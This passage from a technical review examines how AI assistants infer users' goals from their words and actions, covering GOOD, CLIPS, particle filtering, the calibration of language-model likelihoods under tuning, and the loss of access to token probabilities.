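In each round, a language model generates a question for the user, who answers it. GOOD then scores the answer under each goal by prompting a model with the conversation so far and having it role-play a person with that goal. If the list of goals seems incomplete, GOOD prompts a model with the current goals, the transcript and a task description to propose new ones. In every round, it also removes goals that a model flags as irrelevant or unsafe, and any goal that has ranked last for more than a set number of rounds. Finally, it scores the revised list and gives the top few goals to a planner, which can choose actions that serve several of them.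 The process stops when the user is satisfied or after 20 rounds.

For a conversation with $t$ utterances, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid u_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(u_\tau \mid g, u_{1:\tau-1})$$

GOOD's published algorithm computes only the last factor and doesn't carry probabilities forward from earlier rounds. Suppose the user mentions a nut allergy in the first round and a love of chocolate in the fourth. In the fourth round, the allergy is still in the model's input, but only as context for the remark about chocolate. The calculation therefore doesn't penalize a goal such as an almond cake for the allergy, even though someone with that goal would be very unlikely to mention one. The prompt for removing goals includes the whole transcript, so it may catch the almond cake, but that judgment is separate from the probability calculation.

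### The Unspecified Goal

GOOD checks whether the list of goals is incomplete by adding a hypothesis called the "Unspecified Goal". For this hypothesis, the model role-plays a person without being told what the person wants. If this role-play predicts the utterance better than every listed goal does, GOOD requests new goals.

The next table continues the example with invented numbers. GOOD scores the first three hypotheses. The Unspecified Goal scores highest, so GOOD adds lemonade as a new hypothesis.

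| | Probability of her words | Posterior before adding | Posterior after adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.0002 | 15% | 2% |
| Noodles | 0.0001 | 8% | 1% |
| Unspecified Goal | 0.001 | 77% | 11% |
| Lemonade | 0.008 | – | 86% |

If the Unspecified Goal had still been ahead after the second scoring, GOOD would have taken no action in that round.

The test makes sense if a speaker with no stated goal is roughly an average of all the speakers the model can simulate. If the average speaker is more likely to say something than a person who wants cocoa, then hearing it is evidence against cocoa. The Unspecified Goal therefore scores highest when the words are evidence against every listed goal. This lets GOOD detect when all the listed goals have low likelihoods, which normalized scores alone would not show.

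A vague utterance can make GOOD look for new goals when it already has the right one. Suppose a user who wants cocoa says "Whatever you think is best." A prompt that mentions cocoa makes the model assign more probability to talk about cocoa and less to other utterances, so this one might have a probability of 0.002 under that prompt and 0.004 under the Unspecified Goal. That difference would trigger the search for new goals.

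The test can also miss a gap in the list. Suppose the user wants ginger tea and says, "I'd like a hot drink." If these words have a probability of 0.006 under cocoa, 0.001 under the Unspecified Goal and 0.0001 under noodles, cocoa wins with a probability of about 85% and GOOD adds no new goal. To hide the gap, a wrong goal only has to make the words more likely than they would be from an average speaker, and a longer list contains more wrong goals that might do so. Requiring the Unspecified Goal to win by a clear margin would prevent some false alarms but cause more missed goals.

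### How well GOOD worked

Ma and colleagues first tested the scoring step by itself on multiple-choice questions with five options. GPT-4o-mini wrote four paraphrases of every option, and these 20 paraphrases were the list of goals. The program measured how well each paraphrase predicted the original wording of the correct option. A test counted as a success if any of that option's four paraphrases scored highest, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

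| | Without the Unspecified Goal | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 88.3% | 86.4% |

The larger model did worse, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily give better likelihoods. Adding the Unspecified Goal could lower the score only when it outranked a correct answer, which happened on 1.2% of the questions with the small model and 1.9% with the large one. These false alarm rates are low, but the options were specific phrases rather than vague remarks. The correct goal was always on the list, so the test couldn't measure whether the Unspecified Goal detects a missing one. Matching a phrase to its paraphrase is also much easier than working out what someone wants from an indirect remark.

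They then ran the whole system with ten profiles of grocery shoppers and five of people using a simulated household robot. GPT-4o-mini played the users. One shopper wanted ingredients for a chocolate cake but couldn't eat gluten, and another wanted food for a Super Bowl party. Human raters and a language model scored how well the final basket, or the robot's actions, suited the profile.

GOOD scored significantly higher than a version that kept a list of goals but asked a language model to pick the most and least likely ones instead of computing likelihoods. This held in both settings, for both human and language model raters. The language model also rated GOOD's baskets higher than those of a version that acted on the dialogue without tracking goals, but the human ratings did not differ significantly in either setting. Tracking goals may make an assistant's behavior easier to inspect, but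 these results give little reason to expect it to produce better baskets.

The evidence is also thin. Ma and colleagues ran the system once per profile and had a language model score each run 20 times, so the variation in those scores measures the rater's inconsistency rather than GOOD's. The human results come from 13 evaluations for the groceries and 19 for the robot, and those raters never saw the conversations.

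Ghose and colleagues later used GOOD as a baseline for BALI, their kitchen robot, in simulated cooking sessions. When the robot had no list of recipes, GOOD's top guess was right 56.7% of the time, about as often as BALI's when BALI asked no questions. But GOOD caused 13.4 unnecessary steps per session, nearly three times as many as BALI. Most of this difference probably comes from how the two systems chose actions. BALI looks several steps ahead and considers what the cook has already done, while GOOD in this test chose the next action directly from its most probable goal. A small language model that chose each action directly from the cook's stated preferences caused about as many unnecessary steps as GOOD, at 13.1 per session.

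### Comparing sets of goals

In August 2025, the same researchers published a revised GOOD that no longer computes the probability of the user's words. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends the assistance game so that a person can have several goals at once, and these can change during the interaction. Each hypothesis is now a set of goals. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and then add "don't buy dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies.

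The revised GOOD shows a language model the transcript and two of these sets, and asks which is more likely. The winner gets two points for a win and the loser two for a loss. If the model calls both sets likely, each gets one point for a win, and if it calls both unlikely, each gets one for a loss. GOOD compares a random 30% of the possible pairs. With $W$ points for wins and $L$ for losses, it describes its uncertainty about a set's true win rate with a Beta distribution, whose mean is

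$$\frac{W+1}{W+L+2}$$

The assistant may act on a set if this mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02. Three straight wins are enough, since they give $W = 6$ and a mean of 0.875, with a variance of about 0.012. A set that has lost once to another set needs eight wins to qualify.

This method works with models that don't expose their token probabilities, and each comparison uses the whole conversation. But win rates aren't posterior probabilities, so several sets can have win rates above 0.85 at once, and a mediocre set can qualify if the others are worse. The method also gives no likelihood to multiply by the probability of the user's actions. The variance is hard to interpret because it shrinks as a set wins more comparisons, even if the user has said nothing new. The formula treats repeated questions to one model about one transcript as independent evidence.

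The next table gives average scores, in percent, over three runs per profile with GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini again played the users, who were ten shoppers and four robot users. In the last row, GOOD still tracks sets of goals but simply prompts the model to pick the most likely one.

| | Groceries, human raters | Groceries, model as rater | Robot, human raters | Robot, model as rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
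| Full conversation, no goals | 65.1 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| GOOD, pairwise comparisons | 74.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 75.9 |
| GOOD, direct question | 76.8 | 83.8 | 61.9 | 48.1 |

This time people clearly preferred GOOD to acting on the conversation alone. But they saw little difference between its two versions, so most of the benefit seems to come from writing the goals down rather than from the calculation. For the robot, the model's ratings of the two versions differ by 28 points, but people's ratings differ by less than two. Ma and colleagues report that human and model ratings correlate at 0.99 for groceries and 0.85 for the robot. Correlating the three pairs of averages in each setting gives the same figures, and three pairs are very little data for judging whether the model can stand in for human raters.

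The pairwise version did run faster than the direct question. With the reasoning model o4-mini, a grocery run took about 10 minutes with pairwise comparisons and 43 with the direct question, while acting on the conversation alone took less than 4.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

A program can change its list of goals and still follow Bayes' rule approximately. The standard method is sequential Monte Carlo, also called particle filtering, which keeps a limited number of weighted hypotheses, or particles. When new evidence arrives, the program updates the weights as CLIPS does. It can then resample, drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so improbable hypotheses tend to disappear and probable ones get several copies.

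New goals come from a proposal distribution $Q$, which may be a language model that has read the conversation. If $e_{1:t}$ is everything the person has said and done so far, a newly proposed goal gets the weight

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(e_{1:t} \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

Because of the numerator, a goal added late must still account for all the earlier evidence, which GOOD's algorithm doesn't require. The denominator corrects for how readily the model proposes each goal. Suppose that after "something refreshing" a model proposes lemonade 60% of the time and iced tea 20% of the time, although the two have equal priors and her words are equally likely under either. Ten proposals will include about six copies of lemonade and two of iced tea. Without the denominator, lemonade would come out three times as probable, because her words would count twice, once in the proposals and once in the likelihood.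 Dividing the counts by 0.6 and 0.2 gives $6/0.6 = 2/0.2 = 10$, so the two goals come out equally probable, as they should.

Weighting cannot recover a goal that the model never proposes. $Q$ is also hard to compute for goals in plain language, because the model can word the same goal, such as lemonade, in many ways, and the program would have to add up the probabilities of all of them. *Thought-tracing*, a method from *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), keeps weighted hypotheses about what a person is thinking but leaves out the full correction, because most model providers don't supply the necessary log-probabilities.

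Zhi-Xuan and colleagues applied the full method to Block Words, where the only evidence is people's actions. Their program proposes words that would complete a partly built tower, then uses inverse planning to judge how probable each word is. If someone stacks "i" on "nk", the program may propose "pink". If they then put "t" on top of the "p" block, "pink" becomes improbable, because anyone spelling it would now have to move the "t" first. A program that only completed partial words, without inverse planning, would keep proposing "pink".

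On 16 puzzles, the program's guesses overlapped with those of 100 people by 0.33 to 0.36, depending on the number of particles, where 1 means two distributions are identical. The overlap was 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for proposals alone. These differences are small, and even two halves of the human group overlapped by only 0.44. The more useful result for an assistant is that the program was about as accurate as exact inference while tracking far fewer words. Adding speech would only require multiplying the weights by an utterance likelihood.

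### Language models as proposers

In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4 to propose and revise hypotheses about hidden rules. Each hypothesis is a short English description paired with a Python program, which the system runs to check the hypothesis against the evidence. With five proposals at a time, the system was much better than an earlier program that searched through 500,000 hypotheses at predicting which of 250 rules people would find hard to learn.

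Keeping few hypotheses can make conclusions depend on the order of the evidence, as in a game about categories of numbers. People who first see 30, 31 and 33 tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep to it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three. Order makes no difference in exact Bayesian inference, but the model reproduced the effect. The effect was stronger in people who had to memorize other numbers at the same time, and reducing the model's particles from 70 to 20 reproduced this too. An assistant that considers only a few goals could likewise get stuck on whatever the user's first remarks suggested.

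Piriyakulkij and colleagues also built a shopping assistant that uses a language model to judge how well a customer's answers fit each product. But this assistant used a fixed list of products and exact Bayesian updates, so it didn't have to deal with goals missing from the list.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the list of goals change in a system that helps people steer a robot arm with a joystick. Given a description of the scene, a language model repeatedly proposes goals such as "open the oven". The system merges proposals that mean the same thing and gives each goal a starting weight based on how often the model proposed it. These weights serve as a prior, provided the proposals don't already reflect the joystick movements that later update the weights. Otherwise, the same evidence would be counted twice. The goal can also change, so once the oven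 is open, the next list may include putting food in it.

To decide when it has enough proposals, the system estimates the probability that the next one would repeat a goal already on the list:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of proposals so far and $f_1$ is the number of goals that have come up only once. The system stops when $\hat{C}$ reaches 0.95, for example after 40 proposals with two such goals. This formula, the Good-Turing estimator, estimates how much of what the model would propose is already on the list. If the model would never propose the user's goal, the estimate can reach 0.95 with that goal missing from the list.

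Fu and colleagues therefore also check the list against what the user does. For each goal, they compare the direction of the joystick with the direction in which the robot would move to help. If the user is steering away from all of these directions, the robot gives no help, and the language model takes the rejected goals into account when it next proposes some. This check serves the same purpose as the Unspecified Goal, but it is simpler because directions, unlike words, have a natural zero point. GOOD instead has to compare the user's words with those of an imagined average speaker.

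Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks that nobody had listed for it in advance. They succeeded about as often and took about as long as when they steered the arm without help, but they spent less time on the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred the system to the three alternatives they tried.

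## Do the model's probabilities match how people speak?

If an utterance has a likelihood of 0.01 given a goal, about one in a hundred speakers with that goal should say exactly those words. Nobody can check this for a single sentence, but one can test whether a model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often things happen.

Calibration matters more in CLIPS than in a program that only generates text or picks the likeliest goal from one utterance. CLIPS weighs a person's words against her steps, so the size of the likelihood ratio determines how many steps it takes to outweigh a sentence. In text generation, probabilities that are too extreme make the text more predictable but don't change which wording is most probable. Similarly, exaggerating every likelihood ratio in the same way doesn't change which goal is likeliest given one utterance.

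In the three-gem illustration, the request for a red key made the yellow gem more probable than the green, and one step toward the blue door reversed their order. Raising each goal's utterance likelihood to a power $\gamma$ is a simple way to imitate miscalibration. Squaring the likelihoods ($\gamma = 2$) makes the model overconfident about the words, and taking square roots ($\gamma = 0.5$) makes it underconfident. Each cell gives the posteriors for yellow, green and blue, in percent.

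| | Words alone | Words and one step | Words and two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 59 / 35 / 6 | 19 / 69 / 11 | 4 / 83 / 14 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 73 / 27 / 1 | 31 / 68 / 2 | 7 / 91 / 2 |
| $\gamma = 2$ | 88 / 12 / 0 | 55 / 45 / 0 | 17 / 83 / 0 |

With the squared likelihoods, yellow is still ahead after the first step, by 55% to 45%. The robot would bring the red key, which she needs for either gem, but would take longer to work out that she also needs the blue door unlocked. Underconfidence instead leaves the blue gem with too high a probability, more than 10%, and more steps can't correct this because only her words count against that gem.

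Ying and colleagues wrote that Curie seemed reasonably calibrated but gave no figure for this. Their results allow a rough check, because they report a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability of each gem and the truth (1 for the right gem and 0 for the others). Suppose a calibrated model gives two gems 70% and 30%. The first is the true goal 70% of the time, so the average probability of the true goal is $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$. In general, if a model is calibrated over four gems and gives the true goal an average probability of $\bar{P}$, its expected Brier score is

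$$\frac{1 - \bar{P}}{4}$$

At the first pause, when the model had only the instruction, $\bar{P}$ was 0.64, so the score should be 0.09, which matches the reported score. This is encouraging, but it comes from just 20 instructions that the researchers wrote themselves, and overconfidence on some of them could have offset underconfidence on others.

### Why CLIPS used base models

A base model is trained only to predict text, while a tuned model is trained further to follow instructions or please human raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models for CLIPS (Curie in the mazes and davinci-002 in the household) because these gave "more diffuse probabilities". They were concerned that tuned models can be overconfident and can put nearly all their probability on one answer, a problem called mode collapse.

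For the literal listener, the baseline that ignores goals, they instead wanted more of the probability on commands that seemed intuitively correct. In the mazes, they used text-davinci-002, a tuned model, because it had this effect. OpenAI had withdrawn that model by the time of the household tests, so they used davinci-002 at a temperature of 0.5 to get a similar effect. This temperature squares each token's probability before rescaling, which is much like setting $\gamma$ to 2.

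The literal listener needed this correction because it considers every command possible in the current state. Suppose the instruction has a probability of 0.01 under one sensible command and 0.0001 under each of a hundred poor ones. The poor commands together are then as probable as the sensible one. Squaring the probabilities raises the sensible command's share to 99%. CLIPS needs the correction less, since each plan allows relatively few commands. The correction could also do it more harm, since CLIPS has to weigh the words against the person's steps.

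Both choices are therefore defensible, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't report measuring either model's calibration. CLIPS and the literal listener also use different language models, so comparing them doesn't test the method alone. This difference probably doesn't favor CLIPS, since the researchers chose the literal listener's model to improve that baseline's results.

### What tuning does to the probabilities

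*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) supports the concern about mode collapse. It tested models on random choices with stated probabilities. When GPT-4o was told to choose one option 70% of the time and another 30%, it chose the first in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

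They then compared base and tuned versions of three models on five such tasks. The table gives the average total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the target. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

| | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models weren't reliable either. All three missed by more than 0.20 on both of the tasks that had five options with unequal probabilities. But tuning made the models less accurate. For OLMo-2, whose developers released the model at every stage of training, the distance was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of tuning. Not all extra training has this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code and other ordinary text scored slightly better than its base model.

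Jang and colleagues also varied the amount of tuning by scaling the difference between the tuned and base models' weights before adding it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the probability of the favored answer was 0.59 with none of the difference added and 0.95 with 125% of it.

A similar change in how the model scores utterances could greatly exaggerate likelihood ratios. In the earlier example with two keys, the word "red" had a probability of 0.9 if the speaker wanted the red key and 0.009 if she wanted the blue one. If tuning changed these figures to 0.999 and 0.00001, the ratio would rise from 100 to about 100,000. It would then take about 50 steps to outweigh her request, instead of 20, if each step favored the blue key by a factor of 1.26.

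This is only indirect evidence about utterances. A model could fail at the unusual task of choosing between A and B at stated odds and still assign reasonable probabilities to ordinary requests. Other measures of calibration also give mixed results. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares how unpredictable a model's own text is with how well the model predicts human text. Tuning reduced this calibration error in every family of models except Llama 3, where the researchers suspect a fault in the tokenizer's configuration. But the measure depends partly on text that the model generates, while an utterance likelihood depends only on how well the model predicts someone else's words.

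*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) is more favorable to base models. It compares Llama 2 with its tuned chat version on the same questions worded in different ways. The base model was already well calibrated on single wordings, so averaging over several helped little. The chat version's answers depended more on the wording. If this carries over to utterances, a tuned model's likelihoods would depend more on how the programmer happened to describe each goal.

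Training a model to reason can also raise probabilities indiscriminately. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports training a Llama model only on tokens that had received no positive feedback. Right and wrong answers both became more probable on average, even though this training should have made the model's sampled answers less probable.

### Predicting what real users write

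Tuning might still help a model predict people's requests, because it exposes the model to conversations with assistants. But developers usually tune a model to predict good replies, not the messages people send. Those messages may also be harder to predict than replies. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that three base models gave prompt tokens lower probabilities on average than response tokens, though the models could use the prompt when predicting the response.

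In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models predict real users' messages to chatbots, with and without a statement of what the user wanted. GPT-4o wrote these statements by summarizing each conversation without its details. The researchers also trained their own models, called UserLM, on about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. These models learned to produce the user's messages, given the user's intent and the conversation so far.

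The table shows perplexity on a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how many times more probable a typical ten-token message becomes when the prompt includes the user's intent.

| | Without intent | With intent | Factor for ten tokens |
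|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 84.0 | 53.5 | 90 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 35.0 | 20.8 | 180 |
| Llama 8B, base | 90.0 | 40.9 | 2,700 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 40.3 | 36.3 | 3 |
| UserLM-1b | 18.6 | 10.3 | 350 |
| UserLM-8b | 14.9 | 7.4 | 1,100 |

The tuned Llama models had lower perplexity than the base models of the same size, both here and on held-out conversations from the collection used for training. This is evidence that a base model is not always the better model of a speaker. The base models may have done badly partly because their prompts contained little information about what a message to a chatbot looks like. CLIPS gives its base models 12 or 18 examples, which should help.

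However, goal inference depends on the ratios between a message's probabilities under different goals, and a model could get these right even if it assigned every message a low probability. The last column comes closer to measuring this, by showing how much stating the right intent raises a message's probability. The factor is largest for the 8B base model and by far the smallest for the 8B tuned model. If stating the right intent makes a message only three times as probable, the message can't provide much evidence for that intent.

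Some of the base model's gain probably came from learning that the text was a conversation, which would help equally with any intent. GPT-4o also read the messages before summarizing the intent, so some of their content may have ended up in the prompt. The table has no false intents, so it can't show whether a factor of 1,100 is justified or overconfident. A better test would score each message under the true intent and several false ones, then check how often the model's posteriors were right.

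UserLM predicted real messages much better than any of the prompted models, especially at the start of a conversation. Even the 1B version had about half the perplexity of the best prompted model. Training also worked better from a base model than from a tuned one. When Naous and colleagues started from tuned models, the 8B version had a perplexity of 27.3, worse than the 1B version's 18.5.

### How much people's wording varies

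People phrase the same kind of request in many ways, so a model that allows for too little variety will assign low probability to most real requests. Naous and colleagues measured how much the words varied across 2,000 opening messages from each of three sources. Real users scored 94.0%, UserLM-8b 94.6% and GPT-4o 74.4%.

Prompted models also tend to repeat the words of the prompt. Excluding common words such as "the", real users' messages shared only 1.7% of their words with the statement of intent, compared with 2.7% for UserLM-8b, 7.7% for GPT-4o and 24.0% for the tuned 8B Llama. This may explain why stating the intent helped that Llama model so little, since it would have given too much probability to messages that repeated words from the statement.

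This habit could also bias goal inference. Suppose the prompt for one goal says "she wants the red key" and the prompt for another says "she wants to get through the red door", which also requires the key. If the model gives too much probability to requests that echo the prompt, "Can you hand me the red key?" will count as strong evidence for the first goal, even if people with the second goal would usually ask in the same words. CLIPS reduces this problem by describing every plan in the same formal language. With a role-play prompt like the one Ma and colleagues use, the result depends more on the wording of each goal.

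*Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) trains another user model, also starting from a Llama 8B base model. This model takes as input which of six kinds of intent the next message should have. A single language model labeled the intents in the training data, checked the user model's messages and graded the results, so a high grade could partly reflect the grader's own biases. The grades also cover only generated messages, and a user model can write convincing messages without giving the right probability to the one a real person sends.

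A model can perform well on average but poorly for some groups. Naous and colleagues point out that people in the Middle East who speak English as a second language often word their requests differently from Americans who grew up speaking it. They suggest training models for particular groups, but their own models represent a general audience. They don't report separate results for native and non-native speakers.

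Many differences in grammar should do little harm. If someone says "Give me red key", the missing "the" makes the sentence less probable, but by about the same factor for every goal, so it mostly cancels. Differences in vocabulary can do much more harm. Suppose a British guest asks for "chips", meaning fries, and the assistant's model has learned mostly from American text. The model might give the word a probability of 0.3 if the speaker wants potato crisps and 0.1 if he wants fries. For British speakers, the right figures might be 0.01 and 0.8. With equal priors, the model would give crisps a probability of 75% instead of about 1%.

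### Correcting the likelihoods

The simplest remedy is to adjust how much weight the words get. Researchers could collect requests $u_i$ from people whose goals $g_i$ they know, then choose the exponent $\gamma$ that makes the true goals most probable:

$$\hat{\gamma} = \arg\max_{\gamma} \sum_i \log \frac{P(g_i)\,P(u_i \mid g_i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{g} P(g)\,P(u_i \mid g)^{\gamma}}$$

For example, suppose a model gives one goal a likelihood 100 times higher than another, but in such cases the favored goal is right only ten times as often as the other. An exponent of 0.5 would correct this, since the square root of 100 is 10. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, the length correction discussed earlier, also sets an exponent, but it depends on the length of the sentence instead of on evidence about people.

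Ying and colleagues fitted only the temperature for actions, using observers' judgments. Developers of an assistant should instead fit both parameters to people's actual goals, since observers can be wrong or too cautious. They should also use requests from the people the assistant will serve, because a correction for one group may not suit another.

A single exponent can't correct every error, because it never changes the order of the goals for a given utterance. Crisps would still rank above fries. It may also be too crude for a tuned model whose probabilities have collapsed. In Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap between GPT-4o's top two options ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 on a logarithmic scale, and one temperature is unlikely to suit gaps that vary so much. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70–30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

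Another option is to put examples from the actual population in the prompt. If the British guest's household had supplied the examples for CLIPS, one might have paired a command to fetch fries with a request for "chips". Adding such examples seems more promising for base models than for tuned ones. When Jang and colleagues added examples to the prompt of GPT-4o, a tuned model, its average distance from the target fell only from 0.52 to 0.50.

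Asking GPT-4o to describe the whole distribution greatly reduced the distance, to 0.03. On 100 opinion survey questions, the distance from real people's answers was 0.22 with this method and 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as one simulated person at a time. Knowledge of the distribution was evidently still in the model. But a survey question has a few fixed answers, whereas a request can take countless forms, so a model can't list them all with their probabilities.

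Training a model on people's messages can correct both the vocabulary and the amount of variety, which a single exponent cannot, but it requires far more data. Naous and colleagues suggest that UserLM could be a starting point for models of particular groups, so that each would need less data. But they trained UserLM on messages people typed to a chatbot, and someone carrying boxes past a robot may talk quite differently. They tested it on chatbot conversations and on simulated users with mathematics and programming tasks, so an assistant that relied on it for spoken requests would need new tests.

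### Access to the probabilities

Even a well-calibrated model is useless for this purpose if its provider doesn't reveal the probabilities. OpenAI withdrew Curie on January 4, 2024, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can now reproduce their maze results exactly. They expected similar results from davinci-002, which OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes as a replacement for Curie that wasn't trained to follow instructions.

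That replacement, davinci-002, has evidently been shut down too. OpenAI scheduled its shutdown for September 28, 2026, on its *Deprecations* page, and by mid-November no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI also withdrew text-davinci-002 in January 2024 and the version of GPT-4V used in the CLIPS tests in December 2024, so none of the language models in the original evaluation is now available in the usual way.

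The same problem will soon affect much of the later research. OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. LIMP and AutoToM used GPT-4o for their judgments, and GOOD used GPT-4o mini to simulate the users in its tests.

OpenAI's newer models can't simply be substituted, because scoring an utterance requires the probabilities of words that the program supplies. OpenAI's older Completions interface could provide these. It has an option, which Tessl documents, to return the prompt along with the model's continuation, and a program could request token probabilities for both. In 2023, OpenAI said it had no plans to release new models through this interface. OpenAI's reference page lists only three models for it, davinci-002 and two others, and all three were due to shut down on the same date in September 2026.

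OpenAI's chat interface returns probabilities only for tokens that the model generates, and for many newer models it returns none. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, users quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though one user got some probabilities from GPT-5.1. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this restriction goes back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

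Reasoning also makes the probability itself harder to compute. If a model writes a chain of reasoning $r$ before it produces an utterance, then

$$P(u \mid x_g) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x_g)\,P(u \mid x_g, r)$$

The sum covers every chain of reasoning the model could have written. A program could estimate the sum by sampling some chains and averaging, but it would no longer get an exact score from a single pass.

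Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. Anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability of any sentence and repeat the calculation years later with the same file. They can also train the model further, whereas on January 6, 2027, OpenAI will stop letting its remaining self-service customers start new training runs. The model doesn't need to be large. Ma and colleagues got better results from an 8B model than from a 70B one, and UserLM-1b predicted users' messages better than prompted models eight times its size.

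## When people do not speak as the model assumes

CLIPS can infer the wrong goal even if its language model is perfectly calibrated. The language model supplies only $P(u \mid c)$, the probability of the words given a command. The other factor, $P(c \mid \pi)$, depends on how people decide what to say. To model this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to assume that the speaker has a nearly optimal plan, mentions only certain kinds of action, expects the robot to follow the same plan, knows the facts, and chooses afresh what to mention each time she speaks. People often break these assumptions without meaning to mislead anyone.

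### Pauses and uneven work

Ying and colleagues noticed that their 2023 model could misjudge the goal if the human stood still for a few extra steps. They call this anecdotal and give no figures, but an invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose the human needs the robot's help to get one gem but not another, so waiting makes more sense if she wants the first. Under the model, she waits at each step with probability 0.5 if she wants the first gem and 0.1 if she wants the second. If she stops for four steps to answer her phone, the odds shift toward the first gem by a factor of 625.

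The prior over rationality in CLIPS reduces this error. Suppose that, whichever gem she wants, there is a 50% chance that she is acting at random, in which case she waits with probability 0.2 at each step. The four pauses then favor the first gem by a factor of only about 38. With equal priors, the first gem is still 97% likely, compared with 99.8% before. The model treats each pause as a separate choice, although one phone call explains all four.

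The four cost functions in the mazes deal with a different problem, which is that people vary in how much of the work they want the robot to do. In the household, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used one cost function and loosened the utterance model instead. The program works out what the person might ask for by assuming that she will collect nothing more herself. This allows for her asking for all the remaining items, even if sharing the work would be quicker. Neither change helps when someone takes a poor route, which caused the one maze failure of offline CLIPS.

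### Requests outside the list of commands

Suppose the woman says, "Don't unlock the blue door." CLIPS has no command for something the robot shouldn't do. Her words are improbable after every command, but they might have a probability of $10^{-7}$ after a command to unlock the blue door and $10^{-9}$ after a command to hand over the red key, because the first command has more words in common with what she said. The program would then treat her objection as strong evidence that she wants the door unlocked.

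Researchers call this error choice-set misspecification, meaning that the learner is wrong about the options a person is choosing from. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Freedman and colleagues found that its effects range from none to severe, depending on the type of mistake. For example, it does no harm if CLIPS leaves out an action that nobody would mention.

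### Wrong beliefs about the robot or the maze

In the three-gem illustration, getting the green gem requires the robot to hand over a red key and unlock a blue door. Suppose the woman wants the green gem but thinks the robot can't unlock doors. She plans to unlock the blue door herself, so she asks, "Can you hand me the blue key?" Only the plan for the blue gem includes handing over a blue key. If her words have a probability of 0.01 given that command and 0.0001 given any other, CLIPS assigns a 98% probability to the blue gem being her goal. The error comes from assuming that she and the robot have the same joint plan in mind, not from the language model.

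She may also be wrong about the maze. If she hasn't noticed that a red door is already open, she may ask for a red key she doesn't need, and CLIPS will favor goals that do need one.

*Expectation Alignment* (2024) proves that when a person misunderstands a robot or its task, there may be no reward function they could specify that both seems sufficient to them and actually produces the behavior they expect. The robot therefore has to consider what the person believes. For CLIPS, this would mean planning with the map the person believes in as well as the real one. With ten possible sets of beliefs, the sixteen combinations of gem and cost function in a maze would become 160.

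### Asking twice

Each time the person speaks, CLIPS multiplies in another utterance likelihood, which doesn't depend on what she said before. Suppose the woman asks for the red key, the robot doesn't react, and she repeats herself word for word. Multiplying in the likelihoods from the three-gem illustration for each request gives the following posteriors.

| Times she asks | Yellow | Green | Blue |
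|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 73% | 27% | 1% |
| Twice | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Three times | 95% | 5% | 0% |

The model assumes that someone who wants the green gem chooses at random, for each request, whether to mention the key, the door or both. She would probably have mentioned the door by the third request. But if she is repeating herself only because the robot didn't hear, she would do so whichever gem she wanted, and the probability that she wants the yellow gem should stay at 73%. The extra confidence in yellow also makes the robot slower to learn from her movements. After one request, a single step toward the blue door makes the green gem the most likely goal, at 68%. After three requests, yellow is still the most likely after the same step, at 77%.

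Ignoring every repeat would also be a mistake. If the robot heads for the blue door after her first request and she then says "the red key" again, she is probably correcting it. The likelihood of what she says should therefore depend on both her earlier words and the robot's response.

Pu, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, used a speaker model that remembers. Their users show a computer what pattern to draw by placing symbols on a grid one at a time, so each symbol serves as an utterance. The probability of a sequence is

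$$P(u_1,\dots,u_k \mid g) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(u_i \mid g, u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})$$

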